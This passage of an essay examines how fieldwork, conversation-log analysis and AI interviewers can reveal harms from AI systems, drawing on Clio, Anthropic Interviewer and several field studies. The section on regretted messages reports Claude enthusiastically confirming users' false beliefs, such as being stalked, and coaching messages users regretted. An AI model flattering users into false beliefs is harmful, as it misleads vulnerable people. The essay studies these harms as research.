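Those who want to share authority would give the participants' verdict much more weight. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) argues that people should be able to govern "how they are known to the world", and recommends checking findings with them. It draws on the experience of two trans authors, and trans people have good reason to be wary of experts who claim to know them better than they know themselves. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) uses Geertz to criticise AI developers for inferring people's values from their behaviour, and calls for affected communities to have "interpretive sovereignty", or authority over what things mean. Taken strictly, these principles would let participants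 strike out a harm they don't recognise, as DisaBench allowed.

Neither position works well for every disagreement. Suppose a man who uses a companion app has stopped seeing his friends. The researcher thinks the app is isolating him, but he says it's the best thing in his life. If they disagree about how often he sees his friends, they can check his calendar. If they disagree about why he stopped, he probably knows more than she does. Maybe his friends made fun of him, and the app came later. But he could be wrong, and if he cancels plans whenever the app sends him a message, she should say so. If they agree on all this and disagree only about whether he is worse off, more fieldwork won't settle it. She should print his view beside hers and make clear that hers is a judgement.

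Giving participants a veto over the findings is much harder to defend when the harm falls on someone else. A doctor who signs forty AI-drafted notes in five minutes may sincerely deny that he is putting anyone at risk. He should have the chance to correct the researcher's timings and explain what he was doing, but his patients, who weren't in the room, have more at stake than he does.

Existing projects offer little guidance on handling disagreement between researchers and the people they work with, because they mostly avoid it. The Data Workers' Inquiry recruited people who were likely to share its concerns. Even so, one of its worker-researchers openly supported neoliberal economic policies and criticised socialism, which was uncomfortable in a project based on Marx. Miceli and colleagues ask whether they had assumed that workers would agree with them, and leave the question open.

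### New categories, corrected readings or legitimacy?

The best-supported benefit of working with the people studied is finding new categories of harm. People with disabilities recognised harms in answers that the automatic filters had passed, and participants in South Asia objected to pictures in which every object was plausible. Charlotte's "silly work" is a new category of use, though not obviously a harm. Asking a group of outsiders to do the same job would cost little, but none of these projects did so, and nobody knows how many of the categories a thoughtful outsider would have missed.

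There is much less evidence that participants correct researchers' readings. They may do it often, but researchers seldom report it in published studies. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, mapped 131 participatory AI projects and found that the public evidence about them varied widely in quality. Researchers could partly fix this by adding a page to the end of each study that lists what participants objected to, what the researchers changed and what they refused to change. Alcaras and Ricci could have written such a page after their meeting about the draft, and the DisaBench team could have listed the categories that contributors vetoed.

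Collaboration can also make findings more legitimate, by giving the people concerned better reason to accept them. This matters in politics. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan data worker, took her inquiry to the European Parliament, where she could speak from experience and from discussions with her peers. But legitimacy doesn't make a finding true, and it is the easiest of the three benefits to fake. A company can announce that a hundred people participated even if it listened to none of them, which is another reason to ask for the list of changes.

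## Could usage logs or AI interviewers do the same job?

Ethnographic fieldwork is slow, while AI companies already have records of millions of conversations that they could search immediately. An AI model can read those conversations, or interview the users, far faster than an ethnographer could.

### Reading conversations in bulk

Suppose a woman types "write my apology to my sister" into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Her request joins millions of others, too many for staff to read, and she probably wouldn't want them to read it anyway. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to get round both problems by having AI models do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

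1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, leaving out private details. Asked what task the user wanted done, it might answer "draft an apology to a relative".
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then sorts them into groups. The woman's request lands among other family apologies.
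3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each group, again without private details. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, and analysts browse it from broad headings such as "writing" down to narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put them in the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. But the test measured only how well Clio identified topics, and it is much easier to tell that a message is an apology than why somebody wanted it.

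Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes how, in spring 2026, the company let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, each use it to study their own questions in about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo.

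None of the outside researchers saw Claude users' conversations. This protects users, but it makes it hard to notice when a badly worded question sorts conversations into the wrong categories. The groups first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results for Claude's users. The pilot also excluded business customers, so it would have missed a hospital using Claude through a company account.

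The pilot's privacy protections have worked fairly well. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries and failed, according to the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Their safety is still an open question, though, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from summaries of this kind.

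### Messages people wished they hadn't sent

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for those in which Claude might lead people to believe false things, make moral judgements for them, or act for them in ways that went against their values. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user expressing regret.

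Severe cases were rare. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Most often, Claude had enthusiastically confirmed something the user already believed, for example that relatives and intelligence agencies were stalking them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

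About 1 in 5,500 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that people had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. In one group of about 50 conversations, users regretted sending partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. The summary of this group includes the quotations "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", but Clio's quotations are illustrative, so users may not have written those exact words.

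This is a real harm that a test scoring the drafts for grammar and tact would probably have missed. User ratings would have been little help with the related problem of false beliefs, because people who appeared to have adopted them gave a thumbs-up more often than the average user. Those who regretted their actions gave one less often.

The study's main weakness is that it looked at each conversation separately. It would not have counted someone who sent the message, fell out with her sister and never mentioned it to Claude again, so Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher. The model's ratings may also be wrong. They were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a "moderate" case as "severe" would still fall within that margin.

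### Interviews without an interviewer

A company can ask users what happened after a chat. Anthropic (2025) built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews by text. Researchers give it their goals and hypotheses, and it drafts an interview plan they can edit. It then interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Afterwards it helps a researcher analyse the transcripts, and another AI tool groups the themes and counts how many people raised each one.

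The first test covered 1,250 professionals recruited from crowdworking sites. Of the 1,000 from general occupations, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker, who had heard a colleague say they hated AI, told the interviewer, "I don't tell anyone my process". A usage log would show this person's requests, but not that they kept their process from colleagues.

The interview results also differed from the logs. When asked about AI's main role in their work, 65% of the professionals said it worked with them rather than doing tasks for them. In Anthropic's logs of Claude use, people worked with Claude in this way on only 47% of tasks. The two samples contained different people, who may also have used other chatbots or rewritten Claude's output after the chat ended. The professionals may instead have overstated their involvement. A researcher who watched some of them work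 could find out which explanation is right.

In December 2025 the tool interviewed 80,508 Claude users in one week, across 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes people who first said they wanted help with things like email. When the interviewer asked what that help would make possible, some talked about having more time with their families. The follow-up question got past a superficial answer, but asking about people's deeper hopes also encourages them to give answers that sound noble.

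About 17% said they had personally lost time to AI, for example because they had to check its work or because people now expected more of them. A freelance software engineer in France said, "You just have to run faster and faster to stay in place." Ye found something similar during her eight months at a technology company, but the AI interviewer collected such accounts from thousands of people within a week. AI interviews are a serious alternative to fieldwork for finding harms that people can readily put into words.

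One person in South Korea had confided in Claude while a friendship was under strain, and lost the friend. "I should have talked with that friend, not you," they told the interviewer, which was a version of Claude. Speaking to Claude may have made this easier to say, or others in the same position may have been too polite to complain to it. People hurt badly enough to stop using Claude were unlikely to be interviewed.

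In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI or a human interviewer about times they had needed help with their studies. The AI asked an average of 31 questions and the humans 14, and the AI collected about 65% more text. Students gave the humans slightly more specific answers, which scored 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.6 for the AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about three-quarters of a point.

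Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human did. Students may find it easier to refuse a machine, which helps those who want to keep something private but leaves the researcher with missing answers.

The AI was a small model that could run on the university's own computers, and a current one would probably ask better questions. The human interviewers were trained but not experts, and they interviewed by text, without tone of voice or facial expressions. Neither the AI nor the human interviewers were like an ethnographer the student had known for six months. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 28.8% of 66 respondents found the AI's questions too generic and 27.3% thought the interview lacked depth. The paper advises researchers not to rely on such interviews alone for sensitive topics.

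### Five reasons to write an apology

The woman who typed "write my apology to my sister" could have meant it sincerely, or she could have been rehearsing for a phone call, joking, testing what Claude would write, or following someone's instructions. Clio would probably put all five cases in one group because the words are the same. Ryle makes a similar point with a wink and a twitch, in which the eyelid moves the same way.

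| What she was doing | What a log can show | What an interview can add | Whether someone needs to be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologising sincerely | Her reasons, if she gives them, and sometimes that she sent it | How she felt, and what her sister said | Sometimes, since most people claim to be sincere |
| Rehearsing | Signs of practice, such as asking Claude to play her sister | That she never meant to send it | No |
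| Joking | Often clear from the rest of the chat, unless it is a private joke | The story behind the joke | Rarely |
| Testing Claude | Often clear, if she sends ten versions in a row | What she was testing for | No |
| Writing under pressure | Very little, unless she mentions it | A lot, if she feels safe enough to talk | Often, and for more than one visit |

Usage logs are more informative here than one might expect, because people explain themselves to chatbots and a long conversation contains many clues that a single request does not. An interview can answer most of the remaining questions, and an AI interviewer could probably conduct it as well as a person.

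Pressure would be hard for an AI interviewer to detect. Suppose the woman's father pays her rent and has told her to apologise for a quarrel that her sister started. He may be standing behind her as she types the message, and he may still be there when the AI interviewer asks how she feels about it. An interviewer that only exchanges text can't hear him. She may also have decided that the quarrel was her fault, in which case she would honestly say that nobody had forced her.

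Someone who had spent months with the family might know that the father always makes the same daughter apologise. A single visit wouldn't be enough, because he might behave better in front of a guest, and a visitor that evening would see only a woman typing. Even an ethnographer who stayed for months would probably not be in the room at the right moment. She would more likely hear about it a week later. That conversation would also be an interview, but with someone who has reason to trust her and whose family she has met.

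The difference matters for judging harm. A warm, well-written apology helps the woman if she is sincere, but it helps her father if he is making her write it. An evaluator who scored the text would give it the same mark in both cases.

### Could a model write the thick description?

Clio's summaries are short, but a model could write pages about each conversation. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meaning Is Not A Metric* that language models could help produce thick description on a scale that was never possible before, but they don't test this claim.

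They note that large institutions rely on numbers. A hospital tracks length of stay and readmissions, even though the World Health Organization defines health as including social well-being. In their view, institutions reduced people to standard measures because they had no other way to handle information about everyone. Human experts could write richer accounts, but there were never enough of them. Language models can read and write prose in bulk, so institutions could now keep much more of the context.

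Kommers and colleagues' most concrete proposal builds on qualitative coding, in which researchers define themes, decide how to score them, and then go through the material. A model would write and apply a new coding scheme for each situation, and human coders would check a sample. Kommers and colleagues want such systems to keep conflicting interpretations side by side and to combine insiders' own terms with specialists' terms, a distinction they take from Geertz.

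A model could help interpret the apology. It could list the five readings in seconds, add some that a researcher hadn't thought of, and point out odd details, such as the woman calling her apology "the statement". A researcher who could interview her would then know what to ask.

The model can't supply facts that are missing from the conversation, and it may invent them if asked. For example, Anthropic says that if Claude is asked to judge every user's attitude to running, it might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because readers prefer to sit still. This resembles a thick description, with a motive and a context, but nothing supports it. Anthropic therefore recommends allowing "nothing notable" as an answer, and says researchers should read Clio's summaries as interpretations rather than objective measures. It also warns that the summaries sometimes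 overstate safety problems, partly because the instructions for producing them favour groups that clearly describe harm.

Human coders could catch the mistake about running. They would help less with the apology, because they would be reading the same transcript, which doesn't include the father.

Kommers and colleagues raise several objections to their own idea. A model might apply one culture's standards to everybody and hide this behind fluent prose. This is probably the most serious danger, because different ethnographers make different mistakes, whereas one model can repeat the same mistake a million times. A government could also use automated interpretation to police what people think. Kommers and colleagues also draw on the theorists Donna Haraway and Karen Barad to argue that every description comes from a particular standpoint, and that making people's lives readable to an institution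 can change how they live.

They also consider the objection that the problem is political, since powerful institutions may not want to use such descriptions well. They reply that political solutions need the technology first, but that is not always true. Amazon's warehouse workers already describe their jobs at length in public forums, and the company still judges them by their scan rate.

### Participants who don't exist

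Some researchers go further and have a model play the person they want to study. *Feeding the Brain and Selling the Soul* (St. Gray, Kochever and Zarei, 2026) describes how three design researchers who work on future cars tried AI in their own work for nine months from mid-2024. In one experiment, they used models as "mock customers", describing a character, such as a schoolteacher called Bea, and asking the model what journeys she would make.

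A single prompt produced 30 trips, including a visit to an animal shelter to consider adopting a dog. The team had not thought of the first drive home with a new pet, although some of them had made that drive themselves. But when the researchers asked for something new, the models repeated an earlier journey about half the time. Without repeated prompting, the journeys also lacked the variety that traffic and the driver's mood give real commutes. St. Gray and colleagues advise against using AI in place of human participants.

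Their evidence comes largely from their own prompts and notes, so it can't show how accurately models portray any particular social group. The Pakistani men in the images that Qadri and colleagues studied were uniformly bearded. A simulated participant might repeat a similar stereotype, and a researcher who questioned only one would never learn how much real people disagree. Newer models can write livelier characters, but that doesn't make Bea better evidence about teachers unless someone compares her with real ones.

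A researcher who reports Bea's answers as what teachers want is speaking for teachers in the strongest sense, because Bea speaks as "I" without any teacher having said anything. Geertz had at least lived among the Balinese he wrote about, and a villager who read his essay could have objected. Alcoff recommends speaking with others where possible, and researchers can easily find teachers to speak with.

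A researcher who treats Bea's answers as guesses isn't speaking for anyone. The trip with the dog was a useful idea, and the team could have asked real dog owners about it the next day. The problem arises when a company skips that conversation to save money.

### What logs can count, and where to look next

Logs are much better than fieldwork at finding uncommon events. At the rate Sharma and colleagues measured, 600 conversations, about as many as the Paris students donated, would have only a one-in-ten chance of including even one case in which someone acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. An ethnographer could spend years with chatbot users without encountering such a case.

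Logs can also reveal patterns spread over many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that had Claude generate keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across them revealed the scheme, and Anthropic removed the accounts. For such safety work, the company turns off some of Clio's privacy steps so that authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. However, Clio only finds recurring patterns, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse.

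Researchers can use logs to track change over time as well. Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate potential for harm rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. They can't say why, but users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. New models also came out at about that time.

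This question suits fieldwork. The logs point to relationship advice rather than software as the area to study, so a fieldworker could follow twenty people who ask chatbots for such advice and see whether they confide more over the months. Finding them would take some care, because Clio hides users' identities. Anthropic could invite users through a notice in the app, as it did for its interviews, and ask those interested to contact her.

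She could also tell the log analysts what to count. If she met three people whose relatives had made them send AI-written messages, she could suggest that the analysts record whether the user mentions that someone else wants the message sent, with "yes", "no" and "can't tell" as the possible answers. The count would miss users who didn't mention this, but she could ask the people she knows whether they had told the chatbot about the pressure. Their answers would give the analysts a first idea of how many cases they were missing.

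## How far can findings from a few sites be trusted, and what can evaluators do with them?

Three people whose relatives made them send AI-written messages are enough to show that this happens, but not whether it happens to one user in ten or one in a million. A sceptic could also object that the researcher chose the people, interpreted their words by herself and had nobody to compare them with. Most of these objections have a decent reply, but the small number of people strictly limits what fieldwork can find.

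### What can forty people show?

If a harm affects a share *p* of a system's users, each user picked at random has a 1 − *p* chance of being unaffected. If a researcher gets to know *n* users picked this way, the chance that all of them are unaffected is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so her chance of meeting at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of users affected | Chance of meeting a case among 40 users | Users needed for a 95% chance |
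|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 87% | 59 |
| 1% | 33% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 2,995 |

An ethnographer who got to know forty people well, which is a lot for one researcher, would probably find a harm that affects one user in twenty but almost certainly miss one that affects one in a thousand. The rarer harm still matters, because it would affect 100,000 people in a product with 100 million users.

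A harm can exist even if fieldworkers meet no cases of it. If it affected 7.2% of users, a random group of forty would contain no cases about one time in twenty, so by the usual 95% standard, finding none still allows a rate of about 7%.

The formula assumes that people are independent of each other, but colleagues share a manager, software settings and habits they have picked up from one another. Suppose that on 5% of hospital wards a manager pushes everyone to sign AI-drafted notes without reading them, and that nobody does this on other wards. A researcher who knew one doctor on each of forty wards would have an 87% chance of finding the problem. If she knew ten doctors on each of four wards, her chance would be 19%. With all forty on one ward it would be 5%, since either all of them do it or none do. Real colleagues are only partly alike, so the true figure lies in between.

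A fieldworker also has to recognise a harm when she sees it. Suppose she observes forty people and notices only half of the cases. Her chance of finding a harm that affects 5% of users independently falls from 87% to 64%, and if she finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. The forty are also rarely a random sample, because doctors with more to hide are less likely to let her watch.

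Rare faults in single outputs are even harder to catch by watching. In the NHS trial of a note-taker, Cresswell and her colleagues observed 29 consultations. If a fault occurred in one consultation in a hundred, they had only about a one-in-four chance of seeing it.

A single well-documented case can still refute a general claim. If a vendor says that doctors always review the drafts, one doctor who doesn't is enough to disprove it. A case can also show how the harm comes about, which suggests where to look next. For example, if the doctor signs drafts in batches because the hospital pays him per consultation, researchers should check other hospitals that pay the same way, and one that pays a salary, to see whether the explanation holds. Geertz's generalising within cases can explain what happens on one ward, but researchers need to study other wards to learn how far the explanation applies.

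With so few sites, a researcher often learns more by choosing them deliberately than by picking them at random. If doctors sign notes unread even in a hospital that gives them an hour a day to check, the problem probably exists in busier hospitals too. *Nose to Glass* suggests comparing sites across industries and in countries that researchers often overlook. Three very different sites are too few to estimate how common a problem is, but if the same problem turns up in all of them, it probably isn't the fault of one bad manager.

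### Can readers trust the observer?

A doctor who usually signs forty notes in five minutes may read every line while a researcher is standing behind him. Malinowski believed that the islanders stopped changing their behaviour once they got used to him, though he had no way to check. A researcher in a hospital can check, because the software can record how long each note stays open. She could compare the days she was on the ward with the days she wasn't. If the doctor took twice as long when she was there, she would know roughly how much her presence affected him.

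People usually behave better when someone is watching, so a harm that occurs in front of the researcher probably occurs without her too. If she sees no harm, that is much weaker evidence that none occurs. What people tell her, however, may overstate harms, since someone with a grievance may exaggerate it to a sympathetic listener.

Teams sometimes decide against observing people because being observed might change how they behave. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that was building a chatbot to advise university teachers. The team wanted to record real sessions between teachers and the university's teaching consultants, but gave up the idea partly because recording might change the conversations and discourage teachers from coming. Nobody tested whether recording would have had these effects,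 but the consultants depended on the teachers' trust and had little to gain from the recordings.

The objection that the findings depend on one interpreter is harder to answer. Szymanski did the fieldwork for that study and led the analysis. She regularly discussed her interpretations with her co-authors, but no second researcher independently coded the same material. All four of them are computer scientists who study how people use computers. This background helped Szymanski follow the team's work, but she and her co-authors may share some assumptions with the developers they studied.

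Benchmarks also depend on judgement. The error rates Fox and colleagues found in note-takers varied greatly with the instructions they gave their AI reviewer. But other researchers can read those instructions and rerun the test, whereas they can't repeat a conversation that took place on a ward.

Most field studies also lack a comparison group, usually because the researcher arrives after the software. Ye couldn't say how hard the employees she studied would have worked without AI. A hospital that introduces note-taking software one ward at a time could solve much of this problem by letting the researcher start early. She could compare wards that have the software with wards still waiting for it, then see what changes when the second group gets it. If the rollout is already finished, she can look for smaller comparisons, such as a day when the software is down. These are weaker evidence because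 doctors may behave differently during an outage.

### Access, cost and speed

An organisation that lets a researcher in can choose what she sees. It may send her to its best-run ward, and it may also ask to approve her article before publication. *Nose to Glass* quotes a warning that researchers who study powerful institutions often meet gatekeepers who can "resist outside scrutiny". The organisations that agree to be studied may also be the ones with the least to hide, in which case published studies will make the industry look better than it is.

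Technical skill can help a researcher gain some access. Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, describes a "skill-to-access" ratio, meaning that the more useful a researcher is to an AI laboratory, the more its staff trust him and the more of its systems they let him see. Wu's own coding skills were modest but enough to make him a useful member of one laboratory. However, a researcher who gains access this way ends up studying work that is partly his own.

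Researchers can study workers without going through their employer, as Cheon did with Amazon's warehouse workers. This avoids the organisation's control, but the researchers never see inside the building. A researcher who does go in should at least agree on publication terms with the organisation beforehand. The terms could let it correct facts and remove patients' details, but not remove conclusions it dislikes. She should also publish the conditions it set and say which places it wouldn't let her visit.

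Fieldwork takes a lot of time, but it doesn't have to take a year. Szymanski spent 70.8 hours observing over 12 weeks, or about six hours a week, not including interviews, writing up notes or analysis, which can easily take longer than the observation. A company couldn't do this for every product at every customer, and it has no reason to. Wu recommends saving such work for areas that are new, changing quickly or high-stakes, such as health and humanitarian aid. An organisation could also start with a comment box or a log search, and send a fieldworker only when the results are alarming and nobody can explain them.

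By the time a study is published, the model it examined may no longer be in use. Szymanski and colleagues observed their team in the summer of 2025 and published in March 2026, which is a short delay for research but a long one for AI. A finding that a chatbot invents drug doses could be out of date by then. A finding that doctors sign notes unread because they have no time may stay relevant longer, since a better model won't give them more time, and they may read even less once they rarely find mistakes. The NHS doctors' habit of speaking "as if there was a ghost in the room" began because the software missed things. It may disappear when the software improves, unless the doctors have got used to speaking that way.

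A researcher can state whether each finding depends on the model, the way the organisation set it up, or the conditions of the work. Readers would then know which findings to check again after an update.

### How can someone check a field study?

Field notes are the closest thing ethnographers have to raw data. Szymanski jotted notes during meetings and expanded them the same day. She organised them under fixed headings, such as who was present, what they decided, the reasons they gave and what they disagreed about. Each week she wrote a memo on how she was interpreting events, and she later reread the memos to check whether her interpretation had drifted. Wu recorded events separately from his reflections on them.

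An auditor could use a researcher's field notes to check a published claim. If an article states that doctors "often" signed without reading, the auditor could look for the entries behind it and count the doctors and the days. She might find twenty entries about six doctors, or only three, all about the same doctor. Publishing the notes would expose the people in them, so the auditor would have to promise confidentiality. She would still miss anything the researcher didn't write down.

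A second observer can help catch what the first one misses. Two researchers could watch the same ten consultations, write them up separately and then compare. If only one of them noticed that the patient went quiet when the doctor switched on the recorder, both would know to look for it next time. It is best if the observers have different backgrounds, such as a nurse and a computer scientist, because two computer scientists may agree only in having missed the same thing.

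Looking for contrary cases takes little effort. A researcher who thinks tired doctors stop reading their notes should look for a tired doctor who reads every line. Perhaps he once signed a note with the wrong dose and has been careful ever since. If so, tiredness is only part of the explanation, and the researcher has learned something the hospital could use in training. She should report how hard she looked, because otherwise readers of an article with no contrary cases can't tell whether there were none or she didn't try to find them.

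Return visits show whether a problem lasts. Doctors may check every output in the first month and almost none in the sixth, or they may use the software clumsily at first and improve with practice. Returning after an update also allows a rough before-and-after comparison, although staff and workloads may have changed too.

Shorter fieldwork costs less and works best when the researcher already knows what to look for. A week was probably long enough to notice that Thai clinics had different lighting, but it is much too short to get a doctor to admit that he doesn't read his notes.

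Teams can spread the same effort over more places. Suppose a problem exists on one ward in five, and a hospital group can pay for five months of fieldwork. One researcher who spends all five months on one ward has a 20% chance of being where the problem is. If five researchers each spend a month on a different ward, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them is on an affected ward. But if staff take two months to trust a stranger enough to talk about the problem, none of the five will hear about it. Each researcher will also know only one ward, and much of what they learned may never reach whoever writes the report. The group could instead pay for short visits to several wards and a longer stay on whichever looks most puzzling.

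### From a ward to a test

Before a finding such as "doctors here sign notes they haven't read" can go into an evaluation, somebody has to describe the harm, define it precisely enough to count cases, build a measure, estimate how common it is and test a remedy.

The description should include the reasons, because the remedy depends on them. A warning message may help a doctor who trusts the software too much, but it will only irritate one who knows he should read the note but has eleven patients waiting.

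The definition then has to leave most of this out. An evaluator might decide that a note counts as unread if the doctor signed it within ten seconds of opening it. This rule is clear and easy to apply, but it wrongly counts a note that the doctor read earlier on another screen. It also misses a note that the doctor opened, left on the screen, and later signed without reading.

The field observations are also needed to check how well the ten-second rule works. If the researcher watched 200 signings and recorded which notes the doctors had visibly read, the evaluator can compare her record with the notes the rule flags. Suppose the doctors signed 80 notes unread, and the rule flags 60 of those along with 12 of the 120 they did read. The rule then misses a quarter of the unread notes and wrongly flags a tenth of the others.

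Once the evaluator has a measure, they can use the logs to estimate how common the problem is. The hospital group could apply the ten-second rule to every note in fifty hospitals and correct for the known errors. This could be done in a day and would cover far more notes than an ethnographer could observe. The correction assumes that the rule makes the same mistakes everywhere, so it would be wise to watch some signings at a few other hospitals too.

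To test a remedy, the group could require doctors on randomly chosen wards to confirm each drug dose before signing a note, then compare the errors in their signed notes with those from the other wards. It should also send the researcher back to check whether doctors have learned to click "confirm" without looking.

Google's work in Thai clinics followed much of this process. The researchers described the harm, "ungradable" was already a precise category that the software could count, and the team changed the referral rule. Testing the new rule would have required comparing it with the old one for unnecessary journeys and missed disease, but later accuracy studies mainly examined how well the system recognises damage in a photograph.

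DisaBench got as far as a measure by a different route, starting from workshops with people with disabilities instead of fieldwork.

### How a team lost sight of its experts

The team that Szymanski joined had to turn people's knowledge into training data and tests, and much of that knowledge was lost in the process. She spent June to August 2025 with the three-person team at a private American university, where she attended daily meetings, read the team's messages, and interviewed all three members and some of the consultants. Their chatbot had not yet been deployed, so her fieldwork was on how people build and evaluate a system.

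After giving up on recording real consultations, the developers staged a few. Only four people with teaching experience took part, and the transcripts needed a lot of cleaning. The developers then built a simulated teacher that typed questions, and paid 18 experts to answer it, which produced more than 130 dialogues. The experts found the work repetitive, and one expert could manage only two or three conversations before the problems began to recur. The experts' short typed answers also left out much of the reasoning they would have gone through with a real teacher.

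The developers judged that 130 dialogues of typed answers to invented questions were too few to train the chatbot, so they generated 1,000 synthetic ones in the same style and trained it on those. They had no time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly.

The developers drafted the evaluation's criteria for good advice from "best practices" they found online, then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to improve them. A language model would use the criteria to score the chatbot's answers. Some experts struggled to remember that they were judging the criteria, not the chatbot's answers. They noticed that the model's scores sometimes differed from their own, but they made only small edits because they couldn't reword a criterion and immediately see the new score.

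The team also asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers. Reading whole conversations and justifying each score proved too tedious, so the developers took over the rating. They reasoned that after the workshops they knew roughly what an expert would say. They adjusted the model's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones, but small changes to the instructions could still shift the scores.

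They then had to decide which criteria mattered. "If most of the scores are perfect, maybe that criterion is not important," the technical lead told Szymanski. That rule makes sense for choosing between two models, but it is dangerous for judging safety. Suppose one criterion was that the chatbot must never reveal what a teacher had told it in confidence. If both models scored perfectly in almost every test, the team would drop the criterion, even though a single failure could end someone's career. This scenario is plausible, because one of the consultants told Szymanski that teachers sometimes come to them "in a place of vulnerability".

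Each of these decisions was reasonable for three people with little time. An ethnographer's findings could easily change in the same way. For example, "doctors don't read their notes because they have no time" could become a criterion about whether the note is easy to read. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts regularly review the work as it develops. An ethnographer could also review the finished test by checking whether it would have flagged the doctor she watched.

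The study can't show that the chatbot gave worse advice as a result, because it ended before anyone used the system. It also covers only one team, and a company with more money might have kept its experts involved for longer.

### An audit trail with reasons in it

Part of the difficulty is that teams seldom write down why they made a choice. Programmers use tools such as GitHub to record every change to their code, and Meta's AI researchers kept a dated log while training a language model called OPT. Such logs form an audit trail, a record of the steps in building a system. Wu points out that they mostly cover what changed and omit much of the context. He proposes that an ethnographer inside the laboratory keep a second record, an "ethnographic audit trail", of the options, who argued for each and what decided the matter.

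His example comes from a Swiss-Maltese foundation that supports diplomats from small and developing states. Between October and December 2023, he followed its AI laboratory in Belgrade as it worked on a system that transcribes and summarises international conferences. To teach the system what a summary was, the staff consulted a linguist, who divided conversations into questions and answers, and a debater, who divided answers into key points and supporting facts. The system then wrote its summaries in that format. The format came from the people the laboratory happened to consult, but a user might assume it was just how the software worked.

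Wu also recorded a worry that an evaluator could turn directly into a test. The system included a chatbot that answered questions about conferences by retrieving passages from the transcripts. The laboratory's manager repeatedly gave the example of a statement by Donald Trump about a border wall. If Trump was president when he made it, the statement probably expressed the official American position, and otherwise it was only his own. The retrieval software couldn't distinguish the two cases, so a diplomat might mistake a private opinion for government policy.

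The chatbot had a "source" button that let users read the passages behind an answer. A code log would show when a programmer added the button, but not that the manager still worried about missing context. Two years later, an auditor could read the manager's example in the ethnographer's record, write fifty questions about officials who had changed jobs, and count how often the chatbot got their status wrong.

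Wu makes a good case from his fieldwork for keeping such records, but nobody has yet tried them in an audit. He admits that they may take more resources than other ways of auditing a system's ethics, such as scoring it on a fairness metric, and that an ethnographer would have trouble knowing which changes to write up. That choice is even harder if, as he maintains, every design decision is both technical and ethical, because ethical importance then can't help anyone choose among thousands of changes. It might be more practical to start from decisions that staff argued about or later reversed.

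Wu's position in the laboratory was also awkward. He did the research independently for his thesis, but he was a paid intern there and wrote instructions for one of the summarising models. He acknowledges that he helped shape what counted as a good summary. He also hopes that ethnographers will encourage developers to think more about ethics. That may well improve the product, but an ethnographer who has changed how a team works can no longer tell an auditor how it behaves when left alone. It might be better to have one person advise the team and another record what it does.

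A company's lawyers may also object, because a careful account of the safer options the company rejected would be very useful to anyone who later sued it.

### What would European rules accept?

The European Union's AI Act will require companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems to keep monitoring them after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, companies must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from "other sources". This wording neither excludes nor requires field notes.

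The monitoring has a narrower purpose than ethnography. A company must check whether its system still meets the Act's requirements, including that people can oversee it effectively. If an AI note-taker counted as high-risk, a study of doctors who sign its notes without reading them would clearly be relevant, but a study of a clerk who goes home late because the notes are longer probably wouldn't be.

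These duties don't apply yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. If the template includes field studies, companies are much more likely to consider doing one.

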